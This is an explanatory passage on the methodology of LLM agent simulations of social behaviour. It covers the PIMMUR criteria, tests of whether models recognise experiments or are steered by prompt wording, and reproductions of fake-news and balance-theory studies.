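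Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) is the number of headline pairs the model puts in the right order minus the number it gets wrong, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Four headlines make six pairs, so four right and two wrong would score 0.33, about the same as the generic reader. The personas' scores are so low that they could be due to chance. In the third row, the lead is smaller than the difference between the two scores because it covers only the 136 tests in which both versions produced a ranking. Gemini, as a generic reader, often gave every headline the same rating, which produces no ranking.

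The Upworthy archive's publishers have warned that visitors may not have been properly randomized to headlines for part of 2013 and 2014. Without the tests from that period, the generic reader still picked the winner more often, by 11.4 points with Gemini and 22.4 with GPT-4.1. With Gemini, its lead in rank agreement was no longer statistically clear.

Adding personas made the predictions worse here, but this was one panel of ten and one set of tests, chosen from results that Maiorano had already examined. The personas also provided little relevant information for this task, because they mainly describe people's interests and all the headlines in a test are for the same story. That can't fully explain the result, because in a less controlled comparison of Reddit posts, where different titles were used for the same image, the panel was better than the generic reader at picking the top title.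 The study doesn't establish why the results differed between the two sites.

The digital-twin researchers compared their personas with a version that had no persona, which is the useful baseline for simulators, and found that demographic facts barely raised accuracy. HiSim's researchers removed some labels from the personas but never made that comparison.

### Six criteria for a simulation

The wording around the persona can decide a result too. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, who are not the team behind GASim, reviewed how researchers write such prompts. The revised version of September 2026 covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. PIMMUR stands for six criteria that Zhou and colleagues consider necessary for a credible simulation of human social behaviour:

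- **Profile:** agents have different backgrounds, values or personalities.
- **Interaction:** what one agent does reaches other agents. A prompt stating that ten peers have chosen option A doesn't count, because the researcher wrote it in advance.
- **Memory:** agents keep information from one round to the next.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt contains what an agent needs to take part, but no hints about how it should behave.
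- **Unawareness:** the model can't work out from the prompt which experiment it is in.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the outcome with data about people, and not only with a theoretical model.

Roytburg and Ippolito designed their simulator around these criteria, but their results show a gap in the first. Zhou and colleagues' instructions for coding the profiles excluded an agent's base model on the grounds that it doesn't affect social interaction. In the rotated networks, the base model affected interaction more than the persona did.

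Meeting all six criteria doesn't make a simulation accurate either. An earlier version of the review named OASIS as one of only four papers that met them, although its agents reacted to a first dislike in the opposite way from people.

### Recognised experiments and steering prompts

To test whether models are unaware of what an experiment is studying, Zhou and colleagues gave each study's prompt to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They told the models to forget the instructions and name what the researcher was studying. Three models judged the answers. On average, the six identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases.

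To test minimal control, the researchers showed the same six models each prompt with the study's goal and asked whether anything in the prompt would steer agents towards that result. The models answered yes for 50.6% of the prompts. The researchers think the wording in those studies may have determined the outcome before any agent acted.

| Type of simulation | Experiment recognised | Prompt flagged as steering |
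|---|---|---|
| Conformity and peer influence | 83.9% | 39.6% |
| Spread of information and misinformation | 73.1% | 59.6% |
| Polarisation and echo chambers | 63.1% | 53.0% |
| Open-ended agent societies | 25.0% | 56.2% |
| All 576 simulations | 65.2% | 50.6% |

The two problems don't go together. Of the four types in the table, the models recognised conformity experiments most often, probably because the originals are in psychology textbooks, but the prompts for these experiments were flagged least often. The models rarely identified a purpose for the open-ended societies, which aren't based on a single textbook experiment, but that group contains only ten simulations.

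In a pilot with older models, the recognition rate was 50.8%. The difference from the newer models' rate may not mean that newer models are better at recognizing experiments, because the pilot also used a different and much smaller set of 39 papers. Newer models may also have read more of the papers during training.

The steering figure of 50.6% is less reliable than the recognition figure because it depends on which models judged the prompts. GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of them, while Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged only 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, agreement between the models and human reviewers averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

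### One sentence about confirmation bias

Zhou and colleagues also re-ran five published experiments. One was *From Skepticism to Acceptance*, a 2024 simulation of how fake news spreads. Their version works as follows:

1. The software creates 30 agents with names, ages and personality traits, and plants a false story with two of them.
2. In each of 20 rounds, every agent exchanges opinions with three others.
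3. The model summarises what the agent has heard and adds it to the agent's long-term memory.
4. The model writes a tweet giving the agent's opinion, explains it, and marks whether the agent now believes the story.

The original prompt for the fourth step includes the line "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency", followed by an instruction to favour information that fits the agent's existing beliefs and distrust information that doesn't. The researchers compared this prompt with one that left this passage out and one that reversed it. They ran each version three times on each of six false stories, always with GPT-3.5.

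An average of 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end with the original prompt, compared with 32.8% without the passage, a difference of 23.3 points (95% interval 11.5 to 35.1). The published p-value of 0.011 doesn't match the test statistic, which would give about 0.0004, but the difference is significant with either p-value. When the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the difference shrank to 16.1 points, so ordinary wording also affects the result.

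They interpret the drop as evidence that the original result came from agents following an instruction. The agents' written reasoning supports this, since they repeated the line about confirmation bias word for word before endorsing the story. The direction of the effect is odd, though, because 28 of the 30 agents hadn't heard the story from the software at the start. If they were at all sceptical, confirmation bias should have made them harder to convince, and the reversed instruction should have done the opposite. Instead, the reversed prompt gave results closer to those of the neutral one. The passage clearly changed the outcome, but perhaps more by suggesting that agents were supposed to be gullible than by making them biased.

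The reproduction also can't show which version is more like people, because it has no human data on these stories. Removing the steering passage exposed a different fault. The agents drew more on what the model had learned in training, which already included the answer. In nearly every run with a scientific falsehood, such as a story about hurricanes at the equator, all 30 agents disbelieved it within five rounds, which is faster than real people agree.

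The published effect also weakened in three of the other four reproductions. In a game of passing on a message, for example, the meaning drifted faster when agents were no longer told to be as accurate as possible. The fifth result, that a few agents in a growing social network collect a large share of the connections, still held when newcomers chose friends by talking to other agents instead of reading a list of friend counts.

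### Does recognising an experiment change behaviour?

The unawareness criterion comes from research on people, who often act differently when they know someone is observing them or guess what the researcher hopes to find. But a model that can name an experiment when asked may not draw on that knowledge while playing a character. The six models tested for recognition were also mostly not the ones used in the original simulations, so a 2023 study that used GPT-3.5 can fail the criterion because GPT-5.6 recognises its prompt.

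Zhou and colleagues reproduced an experiment on social balance. According to balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in the 1940s, groups of three tend towards stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original simulation, each agent received a prompt listing who liked whom and had to say whether its opinion of another agent would now be positive or negative. The groups ended up balanced 60.7% of the time, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the new version, agents had to infer the relationships from a group conversation and described their opinions in their own words. The share of balanced outcomes fell to 34.4%. Agents who noticed that two of their friends were enemies usually stayed friends with both.

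The references to Heider are good evidence that recognition entered the agents' reasoning, but the size of the effect is less clear. The researchers changed the experiment in stages, and report that letting agents interact made little difference, adding profiles lowered balance by 14 points, and adding unawareness lowered it by 26. But the total drop, from 60.7% to 34.4%, was also 26 points, so the figure for unawareness probably includes the 14 points from profiles. Unawareness would then account for about 12 points.

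Even those 12 points may not all come from awareness. The new prompt hides the theory by hiding the relationships, and an agent that isn't told two others are enemies can't take sides between them, whether or not the model recognises Heider's theory. The measurement also changed, because a program now had to score each written opinion as positive or negative. A cleaner test would keep the original prompt and add one sentence to half the runs, telling the agents that they are in a replication of Heider's work. If the model had already recognised the experiment and was acting on it, the sentence should change little.

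Zhou and colleagues recommend asking models beforehand whether they can identify the experiment, and replacing direct questions with open ones. They also suggest using models trained only on old texts, which contain no descriptions of later experiments. Because those texts also predate social media, such models could help with a study of conformity but not with one of reposts.

### Is a persona an instruction too?

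The minimal-control criterion forbids telling the model how to behave, as a persona does, but Zhou and colleagues accept traits such as openness because a realistic population needs variety. They explicitly told their judges this, but the model judges still flagged personality traits more often than human reviewers did. They also exempt studies that deliberately build a human factor into the agents to see its effects, because specifying that factor is part of the research question.

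Their general rule is that an instruction counts as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported result would probably disappear. The rule is sensible, but it conflicts with the exemption for personas. On the Amsterdam platform, "You hate Republicans" is part of a persona. The platform runs without such partisan statements, but removing them let many more links form across party lines. The statements are therefore steering under the general rule, at least in a study of polarisation, even though the exemption accepts them as a description of a voter.

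Whether a prompt should make users partisan depends on what the researcher claims. If the researcher is studying what happens when strong partisans meet on a platform, partisanship is an assumption and belongs in the prompt. But if the claim is that the platform produces partisan networks, the same words supply part of the answer. A prompt can therefore be judged only against a stated claim, and one simulation may support several claims of both kinds.

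None of these experiments varied the model, the persona and the prompt wording together. Roytburg and Ippolito used one prompt template. The fake-news reproduction used only GPT-3.5, so the 23-point effect of one passage could be larger, smaller or absent in another model. Testing two models, with and without personas, under two wordings would take eight conditions, which is few enough for most of the simulations described here. It would show whether a persona that affects the results in one model also affects them in another.
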